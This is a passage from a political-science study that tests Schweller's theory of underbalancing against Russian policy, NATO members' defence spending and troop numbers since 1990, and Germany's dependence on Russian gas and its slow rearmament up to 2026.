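Borges and colleagues describe Russian policy until 2022 as underbalancing, and treat the full-scale invasion of Ukraine as the point at which Russia finally balanced against the West. They measure balancing by whether a state invests in relevant weapons or takes military action against a threat. But an aggressor does both, so Germany's attack on Poland in 1939 could count as balancing if one accepted Hitler's account of the danger. As evidence that Russia had done too little before 2022, they also rely on Putin's speech announcing the invasion, in which he compared Russia's position with that of the Soviet Union before the German attack of 1941. He was justifying a war, and Ukraine was not a member of NATO and had no date for joining.

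If NATO was a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor, Russia underbalanced badly in the 1990s, and the case is among the best evidence for Schweller's theory, since Russia had a divided elite, a bankrupt treasury and an army that did not always obey. But if NATO had no intention of attacking a nuclear power, the same conduct was sensible nonbalancing. The second view has better support because it fits what Russian officials wrote in 1993 and 1995 and where Russia put its troops after 2000. Russian weakness mattered, but it explains the poor terms of the Founding Act better than it explains why Russia did not build up forces against NATO.

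Russia's military actions since 2008 suggest a government determined to control its neighbours, and willing to fight to keep them out of NATO, more than one that expected an invasion. Russia used large-scale force against Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, two former Soviet republics that NATO had promised to admit one day but did not protect. It never attacked a NATO member. When Finland joined in April 2023, more than doubling NATO's land border with Russia, Russia had already sent most of its troops based near Finland to fight in Ukraine.

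## Why European states cut defence under American protection

Like Russia, NATO's European members let their armies shrink after the Cold War, although most of them were rich and had no trouble collecting taxes. They relied on the United States, and many continued to do so after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They may have been free riding, or domestic politics may have stopped them from responding to threats. But for much of the period they may have faced little threat.

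### The record since 1990

Defence spending changed roughly as follows, as a share of national output:

| | 1990 | 2000 | 2014 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | – | – | 0.9% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Poland | – | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| Germany | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Britain | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| France | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Spain | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
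| United States | 5.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The shares for 2014 and 2021 come from NATO's annual report for 2025. Most of the 2026 shares are NATO estimates from July, which Reuters reported in *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (Bayer, 2026). The oldest shares are approximate, and definitions have changed since. NATO had no German figure for 1990 because official statistics did not yet reflect unification, so the German entry for that year follows estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

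Some of the fall in defence spending as a share of the economy in the 1990s came from economic growth, since a constant budget is a smaller share of a larger economy. But some governments also cut their defence budgets. NATO (2003) lists Belgian spending at 155 billion francs in 1990 and 140 billion in 2000, a cut even before inflation. French spending rose by about 4 percent in cash terms over the same decade, while prices rose by about a fifth.

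The number of soldiers fell further and has mostly not recovered (in thousands):

| | 1990 | 1999 | 2014 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 470 | 333 | 179 | 184 | 182 |
| France | 460 | 317 | 207 | 208 | 202 |
| Britain | 305 | 212 | 169 | 148 | 126 |
| Spain | 275 | 187 | 122 | 119 | 117 |
| Poland | 310 | 241 | 99 | 167 | 253 |

The German number for 1990 covers only West Germany. The 1999 numbers come from *Defence expenditure and size of armed forces of NATO and Partner countries*, which draws on the yearbook of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. France and Spain ended conscription in 2001, and Germany suspended it in 2011.

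NATO defence ministers agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2 percent of output on defence. Heads of government adopted it at their Wales summit in September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea. According to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), an explainer from the American think tank CSIS, three of the 27 allies with armed forces met the guideline in 2014, and only seven of 29 did in 2022.

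At The Hague in June 2025, the allies set a spending target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 percent is for core defence, and up to 1.5 percent can go to related purposes such as infrastructure and cyber defence (NATO, 2026). Governments have to submit annual plans, and the alliance will review progress in 2029.

The next summit, in Ankara in July 2026, did not change these targets. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), the leaders announced more than $50 billion in new procurement and pledged €70 billion in military support for Ukraine in 2026, with at least as much in 2027. The defence intelligence company Janes notes in *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026) that the declaration contained fewer specific objectives than the previous year's.

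Even the older 2 percent target has been hard to verify. In March 2026 NATO announced that every ally had met it in 2025 (NATO 2026). Bayer reports that by July NATO had revised Albania down to 1.48 percent, Slovenia to 1.57 and the Czech Republic to 1.86.

### Before 2014

In Olson and Zeckhauser's model of alliances, small allies make up part of the difference when the large ally cuts its defence spending. In the 1990s the United States cut its defence spending from about 5 percent of GDP to about 3, but its allies cut theirs too, most likely because they all thought the danger had passed. The last Russian troops left Germany in August 1994, and Russia's army was too weak to return.

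American protection better explains why Europe consistently spent less than the United States. But comparing their spending exaggerates European free riding, because the United States also paid for forces in Asia and the Middle East that did little for countries such as Belgium. Europe faced no dangerous and unappeasable aggressor before 2008, so its low spending then was nonbalancing.

Latvia and Lithuania had more reason than most to worry about Russia, especially after its war with Georgia in August 2008, yet by 2014 both were spending less than 1 percent of output on defence. The financial crisis had hit them very hard, and they had been members of NATO since 2004. But the recession and the American guarantee cannot fully explain their cuts, because Estonia went through a similar recession as a member of the same alliance and still chose to spend 1.9 percent in 2014.

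### From Crimea to the invasion of Ukraine

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, few governments could claim they had not been warned. The European allies and Canada increased defence spending by 33 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2022, according to CSIS. Because their economies also grew, defence spending's share of output rose only from 1.4 percent to 1.6 percent. Latvia and Lithuania had more than doubled their shares by 2021, while Belgium's rose from 0.97 percent to 1.04 percent.

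Klin (2023), in *Counterbalancing And Pragmatic Accommodation*, compared eleven formerly communist countries in NATO and the European Union between 2014 and 2021 to find out why some took a firm line against Russia and others accommodated it. He placed each country on a scale from moderately pro-Russian to strongly anti-Russian, based on its dealings with Moscow, its activities in NATO and its support for Ukraine. Lithuania and Poland ranked as the most anti-Russian and Hungary as the least. He then correlated the countries' positions on the scale with nine measures of their circumstances.

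A land border with Russia had the strongest correlation, at 0.82, and distance from Moscow had a negative correlation almost as strong. The correlation for historical grievances was 0.54, or 0.87 without Hungary. Military strength had a weak correlation, and dependence on Russian oil and gas had none. With only eleven countries and a scale that depends on Klin's judgment, small differences between these numbers mean little. Klin also cannot separate geography from history very well, because the four countries that border Russia are the same four he scores highest for grievances. But the gap between proximity and energy dependence is large enough to count against the idea that commercial ties to Russia generally decided policy.

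Klin did not measure domestic division, but one of his variables, the Russian share of the population, is close to Schweller's social cohesion. That share is about a quarter in Estonia and Latvia, about 5 percent in Lithuania and less than 1 percent in the other eight countries. The countries with larger Russian minorities were, if anything, firmer toward Russia, whereas Schweller would expect a large minority with ties to the rival to weaken the response. Klin suggests that Russian speakers in Estonia and Latvia have had limited political influence, partly because many of them lack citizenship. A divided society can apparently respond strongly if the group that fears the rival controls the government.

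Hungary is the opposite case. Its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had a secure government with a two-thirds majority for most of these years, and he used it to stay on good terms with Vladimir Putin. His government raised defence spending, but its officials justified the increase by citing threats other than Russia, such as migration.

European governments disagreed about which danger mattered most. Poland and the Baltic states put Russia first, while France, Italy and Spain worried more about terrorism and instability to the south. The political scientists Hugo Meijer and Stephen Brooks call this disagreement "strategic cacophony" in *Illusions of Autonomy* (2021). They argue that it would persist if the Americans left and that Europe would need many years to replace what American forces provided, so they reject the view that Europe would quickly learn to defend itself.

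Their argument applies Schweller's idea of elite consensus to the alliance instead of the single state. Each government may be united in its view of the danger, but the alliance still responds weakly because those views differ. This fits the years after Crimea well, though it is too generous to some governments. France was fighting jihadists in the Sahel and spent 1.8 or 1.9 percent of output on defence. Spain spent about half that share, so it was not arming heavily against the southern dangers either. Confidence in American protection can explain Spain's low spending, which a low estimate of the Russian threat cannot.

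### Whether doubts about America raised spending

If the American guarantee kept European spending down, doubts about it should have pushed spending up, and Donald Trump's first presidency gave Europeans reason to doubt it. Real spending by the European allies and Canada grew by 1.8 percent in 2015 and 2.9 percent in 2016, then by an average of about 4.6 percent a year from 2017 to 2020. Growth fell to 2.4 percent in 2021, when Joe Biden was in office. The timing fits this explanation, but the effect was modest. Russia had also seized Crimea as recently as 2014, and the United States was adding money and troops for Europe's defence even while Trump complained about the allies.

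The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had a much larger effect. CSIS puts the real increase in spending between 2022 and 2025 at 54 percent, of which about 6 points come from Finland and Sweden joining the alliance. Without those two countries, spending grew by 3.7 percent in 2022, 6.5 percent in 2023, 16 percent in 2024 and 19.5 percent in 2025. So the shock took about two years to show up fully in budgets.

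Most governments passed their 2024 budgets in late 2023, when Biden was president and the United States had about 20,000 more troops in Europe than before Russia invaded Ukraine. Under the simplest version of free riding, the allies should have spent less on defence once those reinforcements arrived, but they spent more. For the first two years of the war, fear of Russia explains the increase much better than doubts about American protection do.

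The increases of 2025 look different from earlier ones. Trump returned to office that January, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports his administration's position that Europeans should take primary responsibility for their continent's conventional defence. Some of the fastest growth was in countries far from Russia. Real defence spending rose 58 percent in Belgium, 45 percent in Spain, 41 percent in Canada and 32 percent in Portugal. NATO's annual report lists all four, along with Albania, at exactly 2.00 percent of GDP.

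The governments that raised defence spending to 2 percent of GDP in 2025 seem to have been paying to keep American protection more than preparing to do without it. Russia was no closer to Belgium than it had been in 2024, and governments preparing to defend themselves would probably not all need to spend the same share of GDP. Some of the increase may also have been bookkeeping. In Belgium, Slovenia and Albania, roughly 70 to 85 percent of it went into a residual category that includes ammunition, maintenance and money the government had not allocated. NATO later moved Slovenia and Albania back below 2 percent. Spain's increase looks more solid, since about three-quarters of it went to equipment.

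Denmark is a better example of a country spending more because it doubted American protection. Trump had demanded Greenland, a Danish territory, and Danish defence spending rose by 49 percent in 2025 to 3.3 percent of output, well above the 2 percent at which Belgium and Spain stopped. But Denmark also lies at the entrance to the Baltic Sea and had already raised spending by 48 percent in 2023, so it had begun to rearm because of Russia.

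Free riding also poorly explains spending by the smallest allies, which it predicts will have the lowest defence burdens, measured as a share of output. Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of a member's economy and its defence burden in 1964. In NATO's figures, the correlation is about 0.3 for 2014 and about zero for 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, three of the alliance's smaller economies, are now its three biggest spenders relative to output.

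The model can account for this if protection is worth less to some members than to others. Estonia's government may trust the Americans to come but still fear that they would arrive after Russia had occupied the country. Estonian forces that can hold the border for the first weeks then provide a benefit that no ally's effort can replace. Spain has most of the alliance between it and Russia, so it has no such worry and can free ride more safely.

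### Whether divided states lagged

Poland is the hardest case for Schweller's theory to explain. The nationalist Law and Justice party and Donald Tusk's liberals have fought for years over the courts, the state media and relations with the European Union. Since Tusk returned to power in December 2023, presidents allied with Law and Justice have blocked many of his government's bills. Schweller's theory predicts that a state with elites this divided will be slow to arm.

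Yet in March 2022 the Polish parliament voted almost unanimously for a law that required defence spending of at least 3 percent of output. Real spending rose by 48 percent in 2023 under Law and Justice, and by another 19 and 18 percent in the next two years under Tusk. Poland had more than two and a half times as many soldiers in 2025 as in 2014. Its parties hate each other but agree about Russia, so elite consensus seems to matter more than elite cohesion when a state has one without the other.

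The Netherlands has been unstable in a different way. Its government collapsed in July 2023 and the next one in June 2025, both over asylum policy, and its parliament has about fifteen parties. Dutch defence spending nevertheless grew 40 percent in 2024 and 31 percent in 2025.

France fits Schweller's expectations better. The election of July 2024 left no party or alliance with a majority. Parliament removed Michel Barnier as prime minister that December over the budget, and his successor, François Bayrou, lost a confidence vote over spending cuts in September 2025. The next prime minister, former defence minister Sébastien Lecornu, resigned within a month and was reappointed four days later. French defence spending rose by only 1.4 percent in real terms in 2025, compared with almost 20 percent for the European allies and Canada together.

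But Britain had a single-party government with a majority of more than 160 seats from July 2024, and its defence spending grew by only 2.7 percent that year. From 2014 to 2025, real spending rose by 28 percent in France and 27 percent in Britain. Both started from higher levels than most of their neighbours, and both have nuclear weapons, which may make them feel safer. They also have large debts and deficits. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, attributes the difficulties of France, Italy and Britain mostly to money. Political division has probably made it harder for France to repair its finances, but a secure British government with similar finances did no better.

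The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) reports that Germany and many Nordic and eastern European countries have found room in their budgets more easily. Most of these countries have moderate debts, and Germany exempted defence from its constitutional limits on borrowing. The European Union has also relaxed its deficit rules for defence and offered €150 billion in loans. European Defence Agency (2026) figures show 23 member states at 2 percent of GDP in 2025, ten more than the year before, although the agency cannot yet tell how much the new borrowing has contributed.

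Political division may have mattered so little because a government that can borrow can put off the argument over who pays for defence. The French government is less able to do this because it already pays a lot of interest.

Spain's resistance to the new target has more to do with what its government wants. Before the Hague summit, Pedro Sánchez obtained an exemption from the 5 percent commitment, and Spain has ruled out spending more than 2.1 percent. The Spanish government's *Spain in NATO* (2026) argues that reaching 5 percent would require up to €780 billion over ten years, or about €3,500 a year for every employed person, and would be incompatible with the country's welfare model. It also claims that Spain meets NATO's military capability targets better than the European average and has more troops deployed abroad on the alliance's eastern flank than any other ally.

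In April 2025 Sánchez's cabinet approved more than €10 billion in additional defence and security spending, one of the largest increases in the alliance, without putting it to a vote in parliament. This suggests that he can spend more when he wants to, even though he leads a minority coalition that depends on left-wing parties opposed to rearmament. Trubowitz and Harris's explanation of Chamberlain, that he preferred to spend at home and saw a way to avoid a large arms programme, therefore fits Sánchez better than Schweller's does. Unlike Chamberlain, however, Sánchez governs a country that is in little danger of attack.

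### How long rearmament takes

A brigade funded this year may not be ready until the 2030s. In September 2024 Guntram Wolff and colleagues at the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, estimated that Germany, at the pace it was then ordering weapons, would need about 40 years to return to its 2004 number of tanks and about 100 years for howitzers.

These figures are more useful as a measure of how slowly Germany began than as a forecast, because orders have increased greatly since and Germany does not need as many tanks as it had in 2004. A February 2025 estimate by the Kiel Institute and Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, is more useful for judging the present targets. They estimated that replacing American forces in a war with Russia would require roughly 300,000 additional troops and €250 billion a year, which would bring European defence spending to about 3.5 percent of output.

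Europe is not on course to reach that core target by 2035. Janes expects real growth in non-American allies' defence spending to slow from about 10 percent a year since 2022 to low single digits. It forecasts that they will spend an average of only 2.5 percent of output in 2030, which would leave most of the increase to the last five years. Higher prices also absorb some of the money. The Spanish government, which has an interest in making this point, says that weapons and ammunition prices have risen by more than 20 percent since 2022 in countries with comparable data.

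Governments may find it harder to recruit soldiers than to raise money. Germany's defence budget more than doubled in real terms between 2014 and 2025, but its forces grew by only about 3,500 people. The number of British soldiers fell by a quarter over the same period. A government can borrow to buy tanks, but it has to persuade or compel people to serve in them, so the domestic limits that Schweller describes may matter more for recruitment than for spending.

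### Which explanation fits which states

Before 2008, European states cut defence mostly because they faced no threat. Between Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Spain, Belgium and much of western Europe spent little because they were far from Russia and could free ride on American protection. Since 2022, Poland, the Baltic states and the Nordic countries have rearmed because they fear Russia, while American pressure better explains the increases in countries that stopped at 2 percent of GDP. France and Britain have lagged mainly because they lack money.

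Whether Europe's weak response after Russia seized Crimea was underbalancing depends on how certain American protection was. As long as American forces were sure to come, no European country's own effort was essential, so the strict definition did not apply. But in June 2026, according to CSIS, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe. A president can withdraw troops much faster than Europe can replace them. Governments that saved money on defence between 2014 and 2022 were therefore betting that future American presidents would keep troops in Europe, and several would now lose that bet if the troops left.

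Domestic division has been a poor explanation so far, but states are only beginning to pay for rearmament. Poland is running one of the largest budget deficits in the European Union. If its parties still vote together when they have to raise taxes or cut pensions to pay for the army, that will show that agreement about a threat can overcome almost any other division. Schweller's explanation will have been wrong only about when division takes effect if the parties start to fight over who pays.

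## Why Germany tied itself to Russia until 2022

Unlike Poland's main parties, Germany's two largest got along well enough to govern together for twelve of Angela Merkel's sixteen years as chancellor, and until 2022 they largely agreed that Russia was a partner. Germany had only two chancellors between October 1998 and December 2021, the Social Democrat Gerhard Schröder and then Merkel, a Christian Democrat. By Schweller's four measures, Germany should have been among the states least likely to neglect a danger. Yet it depended more on Russian gas after the annexation of Crimea than before. It also let Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, take over its largest gas storage site while the German army ran short of working equipment.

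### The case for trading with Moscow

After taking office in 1969, Chancellor Willy Brandt adopted Ostpolitik, or "eastern policy", an attempt to improve West Germany's relations with the communist bloc. His adviser Egon Bahr had argued since 1963 that the West was more likely to change communist governments by dealing with them than by isolating them. In 1970 West German firms agreed to supply steel pipe in return for Soviet gas. The Reagan administration tried to block a larger pipeline in the early 1980s because it feared that Moscow would gain leverage over Western Europe. But the Soviet Union kept delivering gas until its collapse, and in 1990 it let Germany reunify. Many Germans, especially Social Democrats, concluded that trade and talks had helped to end the Cold War, and "change through trade" became their policy toward Russia too.

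Defenders of the policy thought the gas trade would restrain both sides. No pipeline ran from Russia's western Siberian fields to China, and Germany could not quickly find another supplier, so a cutoff would hurt both countries. Russian gas was also cheaper than liquefied gas from overseas. Germany needed more Russian gas as Dutch production fell and, after 2011, as it closed its nuclear plants.

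However, Germany depended on Russian gas more than Russia depended on German payments for it. In 2021 Russia earned about three times as much from oil as from gas, so it could manage for a while without those payments, and a cutoff would raise the price of whatever gas it still sold. Germany could not get through a winter without gas, which heated half of its 41.5 million households (Eckert and Abnett 2022).

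Christian Democrats had their own reasons for the policy. In *How Germany misread Russia for three decades*, Asschenfeldt (2026) reviews a recent history by Bastian Scianna of the University of Potsdam. Scianna finds that Helmut Kohl, chancellor until 1998, wanted to bring Russia into the Western order as the United States had brought in West Germany after 1945. But Boris Yeltsin told Kohl as early as 1991 that Crimea would eventually have to rejoin Russia. Asschenfeldt adds that the Cold War was a poor precedent for later policy, because West Germany had bought only about 30 percent of its imported gas from the Soviet Union and had spent more than twice the share of its output on defence that Merkel's governments did.

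### Two pipelines, a gas store and a shrinking army

In September 2005, days before the election that ended Schröder's chancellorship, he and Vladimir Putin backed a gas pipeline under the Baltic Sea. Within weeks of stepping down, he became chairman of the shareholders' committee of Nord Stream, the company that would build it. The pipeline opened in November 2011. In September 2015, eighteen months after Russia annexed Crimea, Gazprom and five European companies agreed to build a second one, Nord Stream 2, which would have the same capacity and, like the first, bypass Poland and Ukraine.

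Russia's share of German gas imports changed roughly as follows:

| 1980s | 2013 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | just under 40% | 55% | 52% | 22% |

The 2020 share comes from OSW (2022), a Polish research institute, and the last two from the German energy regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2023). Germany re-exports some of the gas it imports, but Russia's share of German consumption was similar, at 55 percent in 2021 and about 20 percent in 2022, according to figures from the industry association BDEW reported by Bloomberg (2022). OSW attributes the growth in Russia's share mainly to the first pipeline and falling imports from the Netherlands. Russian pipeline deliveries to Europe also grew, despite a two-week cutoff in January 2009 and the annexation of Crimea, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University.

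Gazprom also acquired the gas storage site at Rehden in September 2015, in a swap that gave the German chemical company BASF stakes in Siberian gas fields. BASF had called off the deal the previous December because of the political climate, then revived it. Sigmar Gabriel, the Social Democratic economy minister, approved the sale. Rehden had about a fifth of Germany's gas storage capacity, according to OE Digital's *How Dependent is Germany on Russian Gas?* In September 2021, German storage sites were on average 64 percent full, while Rehden was 4 percent full. German intelligence had indications that the Kremlin was preventing Gazprom from refilling it, Kyiv Post reports.

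The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, had about 2,100 Leopard 2 tanks at the end of the Cold War. A 2011 reform plan kept 225. In late 2017, none of the navy's six submarines could go to sea. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the head of the army, Alfons Mais, wrote that his force was "more or less bare".

Germany took some steps against Russia, but they were half measures. Merkel helped persuade the European Union to impose sanctions in 2014, German troops led a NATO battalion in Lithuania from 2017, and defence spending rose slightly as a share of output.

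### Belief, business and coalition politics

The German government had plenty of evidence against its view of Russia. Katja Gloger, a former Moscow correspondent, and Georg Mascolo, a former editor of Der Spiegel, collected much of it in *Das Versagen* ("The Failure", 2025). According to Kyiv Post's review of the book, the foreign intelligence service sent Schröder a secret dossier in 1998 on ties between Russia's security services and organized crime, and the service distrusted Putin from the start. German officials still helped modernize Putin's army. In 2011 the arms company Rheinmetall signed a €135 million contract to build a combat training centre at Mulino in Russia, and the Russians wanted seven more. The government withdrew the export licence only after Russia annexed Crimea.

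Officials who supported the centre reasoned that military cooperation would create trust, and some later admitted they were wrong. Gabriel has called the idea that economic integration could bring political change "the greatest failure of German foreign policy". Such admissions are evidence that the belief was sincere, but they are also convenient for the officials, because admitting to a mistaken idea is less embarrassing than admitting to a favour to business.

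Business influenced Germany's Russia policy. In 2008, the year Russia invaded Georgia, foreign minister Frank-Walter Steinmeier launched a "modernization partnership" with Moscow that industrial lobby groups had helped to design. Kirshner's and Lobell's theories predict such pressure from firms that profited from the trade. But Russia took only about 3 percent of German exports in 2013, and Merkel accepted sanctions the next year even though they hurt exporters. Cheap gas mattered to far more companies, so industrial interests explain Nord Stream 2 better than the state of the army.

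An inquiry in the northeastern state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, where both pipelines come ashore, examined business influence in unusual detail. After the United States threatened sanctions against companies working on Nord Stream 2, the state set up a "climate foundation" in early 2021, funded mostly by Gazprom, that helped finish the pipeline. The inquiry questioned about 90 witnesses over four years, and the state parliament adopted its report in July 2026, according to MOPO's *Nord-Stream-2–Untersuchung beendet*. Matthias Warnig, who had run the pipeline company, said the idea for the foundation came from the company. The Social Democrats, who led the state government, replied that the inquiry had found no evidence of Russian control.

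Constanze Oehlrich, a Green politician on the committee, went further in her dissenting report, *Sondervotum der Abgeordneten Constanze Oehlrich* (2026), concluding that the state government and the company shared and coordinated drafts of cabinet papers. She also quotes the record of an April 2014 meeting between the state's premier, Erwin Sellering, and a Russian governor. Sellering's only recorded concern about Crimea was that Russia might send it the ferries that served a port in his state.

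Her party opposed the pipeline, but she found that Russia was only the state's fifth or sixth largest trading partner between 2016 and 2018, and its fifteenth in 2020, which makes a purely economic explanation less likely. Sellering's successor, Manuela Schwesig, testified that her government had backed the pipeline out of conviction, taz reports. The small amount of trade makes her claim believable, although a poor state may value even a few hundred pipeline jobs.

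The Social Democrats made German policy friendlier to Russia, but the policy did not depend on them. The journalists Markus Wehner and Reinhard Bingener, whose book Asschenfeldt also reviews, argue that it did. They blame a network of Social Democrats and businessmen around Schröder, and note that the party has been in every government but one since 1998. In that one, from 2009 to 2013, Merkel governed with the pro-business Free Democrats, and Germany still opened the first pipeline, suspended conscription and approved the training centre at Mulino. Her party or its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, also held the defence ministry throughout her chancellorship.

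American protection made a small army seem safe and let Germany pay for generous pensions and health care without higher taxes. This fits Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of free riding and Trubowitz and Harris's explanation of Chamberlain's policy. But a government relying on the United States had good reason not to annoy it. Germany pursued Nord Stream 2 despite strong American objections, so free riding cannot explain the pipeline.

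### Warnings from interested parties

In 2006 Poland's defence minister, Radosław Sikorski, compared the first Nord Stream pipeline to the pact between Hitler and Stalin that divided his country, according to European Pravda's *What Angela Merkel recalled and what she refused to admit* (2024). The Baltic states objected too. Anheier (2024) writes that Merkel later backed Nord Stream 2 despite warnings from the United States and other allies that it would make Putin more dangerous.

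Germans found these warnings easy to discount because the people giving them also had something to gain. Ukraine and Poland earned transit fees from the older pipelines, and American companies wanted to sell liquefied gas. Poles and Balts had suffered under Soviet rule, and many Germans thought this made them biased rather than expert. In June 2021 Merkel and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, still proposed a European Union summit with Putin. DW reports that Poland and the Baltic states opposed it because they did not want to reward him before he made concessions in eastern Ukraine.

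Russia evidently did not need a gas route around Ukraine to attack it. Nord Stream 2 never delivered any gas commercially, and Russia kept sending gas through Ukraine until the end of 2024. Some critics of the pipeline therefore claimed too much. Oehlrich, for example, sees it as part of Russia's preparations for war, and points out that Russia invaded Ukraine three weeks after workers finished the last tasks on it.

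### Merkel's defence

Merkel denies ever believing that trade would transform Russia, DW reports. In a December 2022 interview with Die Zeit, she argued that critics of old decisions forget the circumstances, and that the alternatives to Russian gas were more expensive. She thought that blocking Nord Stream 2 would have dangerously worsened relations while she was trying to preserve the Minsk agreements, the 2014 and 2015 ceasefire deals for eastern Ukraine. In her 2024 memoir, according to the AFP report *No regrets*, she still thinks she was right to maintain contacts and trade with one of the world's two main nuclear powers.

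Merkel also told Die Zeit that the first Minsk agreement had been an attempt to give Ukraine time, and that Ukraine had used it to become stronger. Ukraine's army was much better in 2022 than in 2014. But a government buying time should use it to arm, and Merkel refused to send Ukraine weapons, leaving that mostly to the United States and Britain. Germany also rearmed slowly. She conceded in the same interview that Germany should have reacted faster to Russian aggressiveness.

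If Merkel distrusted Russia as much as she now says, she could have insured against a cutoff while still buying its gas. Lithuania opened a terminal for liquefied gas in 2014 and Poland received its first shipment at its own terminal the next year, but Germany built none. Olaf Scholz, Merkel's last finance minister and then her successor, told the Mecklenburg-Vorpommern inquiry that he had long campaigned for such terminals, according to ARY News' *Former German chancellor Scholz testifies at Nord Stream inquiry* (2025). But when he offered up to €1 billion in public money for terminals in 2020, he asked the United States to let Germany finish the pipeline in return.

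Germany could have afforded to protect itself against a cutoff of Russian gas. Within ten months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it opened its first terminal for importing liquefied natural gas and passed a law requiring companies to fill their gas stores. Its failure to take these steps earlier suggests that German leaders, including Merkel, did not seriously expect Putin to stop the gas, even if they disliked him.

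### From the speech to the money

Scholz, a Social Democrat, suspended the approval of Nord Stream 2 on 22 February 2022, two days before the invasion. On 27 February he told parliament that the war was a historic turning point. He announced a special fund of €100 billion for the armed forces and promised to spend more than 2 percent of output on defence every year. Germany had the same voters, the same constitution and most of the same leading politicians as a week earlier, but the voters and politicians now saw Russia differently.

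Germany was slower to give up Russian gas and opposed an immediate European embargo. Russia ended up making most of the cuts itself. Deliveries through the first Nord Stream pipeline were down 60 percent in June and later 80 percent, and they stopped at the beginning of September, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. Later that month, explosions that German investigators blame on a Ukrainian team damaged both Nord Stream pipelines.

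Germany was also slow to spend the money for the army. The fund required a constitutional amendment, which parliament passed in June 2022 with the votes of the Christian Democratic opposition. The armed forces spent none of the fund that year and only about a quarter by the end of 2024. The defence ministry had placed orders for nearly all the rest, but it pays for most weapons as they arrive, and parliament's budget committee must approve each contract above €25 million.

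By then the parties agreed about the danger but not about who should pay for the response. Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024 in a dispute over the budget, including whether to borrow more to help Ukraine. Germany's constitution strictly limited borrowing, and the election of February 2025 left the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens seven seats short of the two-thirds majority they needed to change it. They therefore held the vote in the outgoing parliament, which on 18 March 2025, a week before the new members took their seats, voted by 512 to 206 to exempt defence spending above 1 percent of output from the limit. Germany took three years after Scholz's speech to secure a lasting source of money, and might have taken longer if the old parliament had already dissolved.

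Since then money has been plentiful. Defence minister Boris Pistorius expected little resistance in parliament to his 2027 budget request (Höller, *German defense minister sees smooth sailing in parliament*, 2026). Planned defence spending for that year is €139.4 billion, including money from the special fund (Hausding, *Deutlicher Anstieg bei den Verteidigungsausgaben*, 2026). The 2026 figure was about €108 billion. Parliament approved the 2027 federal budget, with borrowing of €210 billion, on 27 November 2026 (Euronews, *German Bundestag approves record 2027 budget as borrowing hits €210bn*, 2026). Recruitment remains harder. A law in force since January 2026 makes young men fill in a questionnaire about military service, but they can still decline to serve.

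### Agreement on the wrong assessment

It is uncertain whether German policy before 2022 was underbalancing in Schweller's strict sense. Russia was dangerous to Ukraine, and in hindsight probably no acceptable concession would have satisfied it. But the United States protected Germany itself, so German efforts were essential only if they could have helped deter Russia from attacking Ukraine. Scianna thinks Germany was the only European country that could have led a change of course. That makes it plausible that German policy was underbalancing, but nobody knows whether a tougher Germany would have changed Putin's mind.

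Schweller's looser definition clearly covers Germany, because its leaders failed to recognize the threat. His explanation fits Germany less well, because he expects internally divided states to underbalance and Germany's leaders largely agreed about Russia.

Germany has also become more divided over Russia as its response has grown stronger. In 2015 the country was more united on Russia and had a much weaker defence policy. The far-right AfD, which finished second in the 2025 election, asked parliament in November 2026 to call for an end to European sanctions on Russian energy, according to the Bundestag's *AfD fordert Diesel-Abkommen mit Russland nach US-Vorbild* (2026).

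As with India's policy toward China, the theory fits if we count only agreement that the threat is serious, a reading that Schweller allows. By that measure, agreement in Germany was low before 2022 and high afterwards, at least among the governing parties, and policy changed when agreement did. But the theory then explains less, because leaders who see no danger would not be expected to arm against it, and it doesn't explain why German leaders saw none. The reasons include what politicians believed about the end of the Cold War, a distrust of military power that goes back to the Nazi past, and the benefits of cheap gas, none of which is a form of political division.

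Agreement among the main parties also made the mistake harder to correct. Political rivals usually have a reason to expose each other's errors, but neither large party could attack the other over a policy they had made together. The smaller parties did not offer a full alternative. In the 2017 election, the Greens opposed Nord Stream 2 but rejected NATO's 2 percent defense spending target, while Merkel's party nominally accepted the target and supported the pipeline.

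## Whether the theory can be tested

Whether Germany before 2022 supports or contradicts Schweller's theory depends on whether elite consensus means any agreement among leaders or only agreement that a threat is grave. To test the theory, researchers have to choose between these definitions before they look at what the country did, because otherwise they could pick whichever one fits.

### Coding, hindsight and the choice of cases

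Researchers may find it hard to rate elite consensus the same way in every country. Two historians could read the same French papers from 1936 and disagree about whether a minister who feared Germany but opposed mobilizing belonged with the realists or the pessimists. Schweller could reply that historians routinely make such judgments and defend them with evidence. That answer is fair for a single country but weaker for a comparison, because readers need to know that the same amount of disagreement would have received the same rating in France and Argentina.

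The theory also has four variables, which allow sixteen combinations, more than the book's half-dozen or so main cases can cover. One answer is that each case contains many decisions. For example, a historian can follow dozens of British spending requests between 1934 and 1939 and see why ministers cut them. This can show that fear of voters reduced British spending, but not that it usually reduces spending, because the same few ministers handled all the requests.

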